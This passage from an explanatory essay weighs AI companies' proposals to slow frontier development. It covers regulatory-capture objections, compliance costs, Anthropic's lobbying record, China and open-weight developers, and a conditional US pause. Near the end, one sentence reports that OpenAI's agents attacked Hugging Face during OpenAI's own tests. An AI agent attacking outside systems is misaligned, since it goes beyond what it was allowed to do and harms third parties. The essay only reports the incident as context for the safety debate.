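David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the companies are free to slow down now. Since they have not, he sees their request as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it from competitors. Aidan Gomez, who leads the AI company Cohere, worries that a few firms would write the rules for all the others. Trent likewise calls pacing a "moat" around the companies already ahead.

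In a social dilemma, companies that sincerely want a general slowdown still won't slow down alone. Sacks is right that the companies could slow down, but their failure to do so doesn't show whether they are sincere, since companies looking for protection would behave the same way.

Whom a proposed rule would hurt is better evidence. Suppose risk assessments and evaluators cost every frontier company $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with $200 million would spend 10 percent. A rule like this protects large companies from small ones. A waiting period does the opposite, because it delays whichever company has just built a much more capable model and gives its competitors time to catch up. Amodei proposed both kinds of rule.

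Anthropic's record on state laws is also mixed. In October someone leaked a bill that the company had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He added that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that wanted only protection would not ask for this. But if Congress takes up the issue, the text that Anthropic lobbies for will be better evidence of what it wants than Amodei's essay.

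Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the company winning the race should set its pace. He points out elsewhere that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. This is more an argument for a government agency that the companies do not control than an argument against slowing down. It also applies to evaluators, who have a reason not to displease a company that chooses them and can dismiss them.

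### China and developers outside the agreement

Even if every American company slowed down, Chinese companies might not. Amodei accepts that democracies acting by themselves can therefore slow down only by the length of their lead. If American companies are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies continue as before, the lead will last a year, and the Americans will then be six months behind where they would otherwise have been. Amodei wants to keep export controls on advanced chips so that the lead doesn't shrink faster. In his November essay, as Mowshowitz summarises it, he argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

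Lifland agrees that slowing down in the United States would help, but thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. No estimate of the American lead is nearly that long. On this view, the companies' proposals can reduce the danger somewhat, but only an agreement with China can reduce it to the level that Amodei says is possible.

Other critics point to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of these developers are in China, and none would have to obey an agreement between American companies. *America First*, a newsletter post, replies that some of their progress may depend on American models, so they might slow down too. If halving the speed of American companies also slowed Chinese ones by a quarter, the same six-month lead would last two years instead of one, and the total delay would be twelve months instead of six. The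 post calls this speculation and says nobody has good figures for how much the open developers rely on American work.

It also suggests that American companies could delay the release of new models without slowing their internal progress as much, and so keep their lead. Delaying releases would give society more time to prepare for each model. But it would do little about the danger that led Amodei to write in September, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

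Lifland would prefer the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. This is Irving's conditional pause applied to countries. It limits what the United States can lose if the government recognises a failed negotiation before its lead runs out. A lead of several months leaves little time for that. The Baruch Plan talks took more than six months to reach a vote, and then failed.
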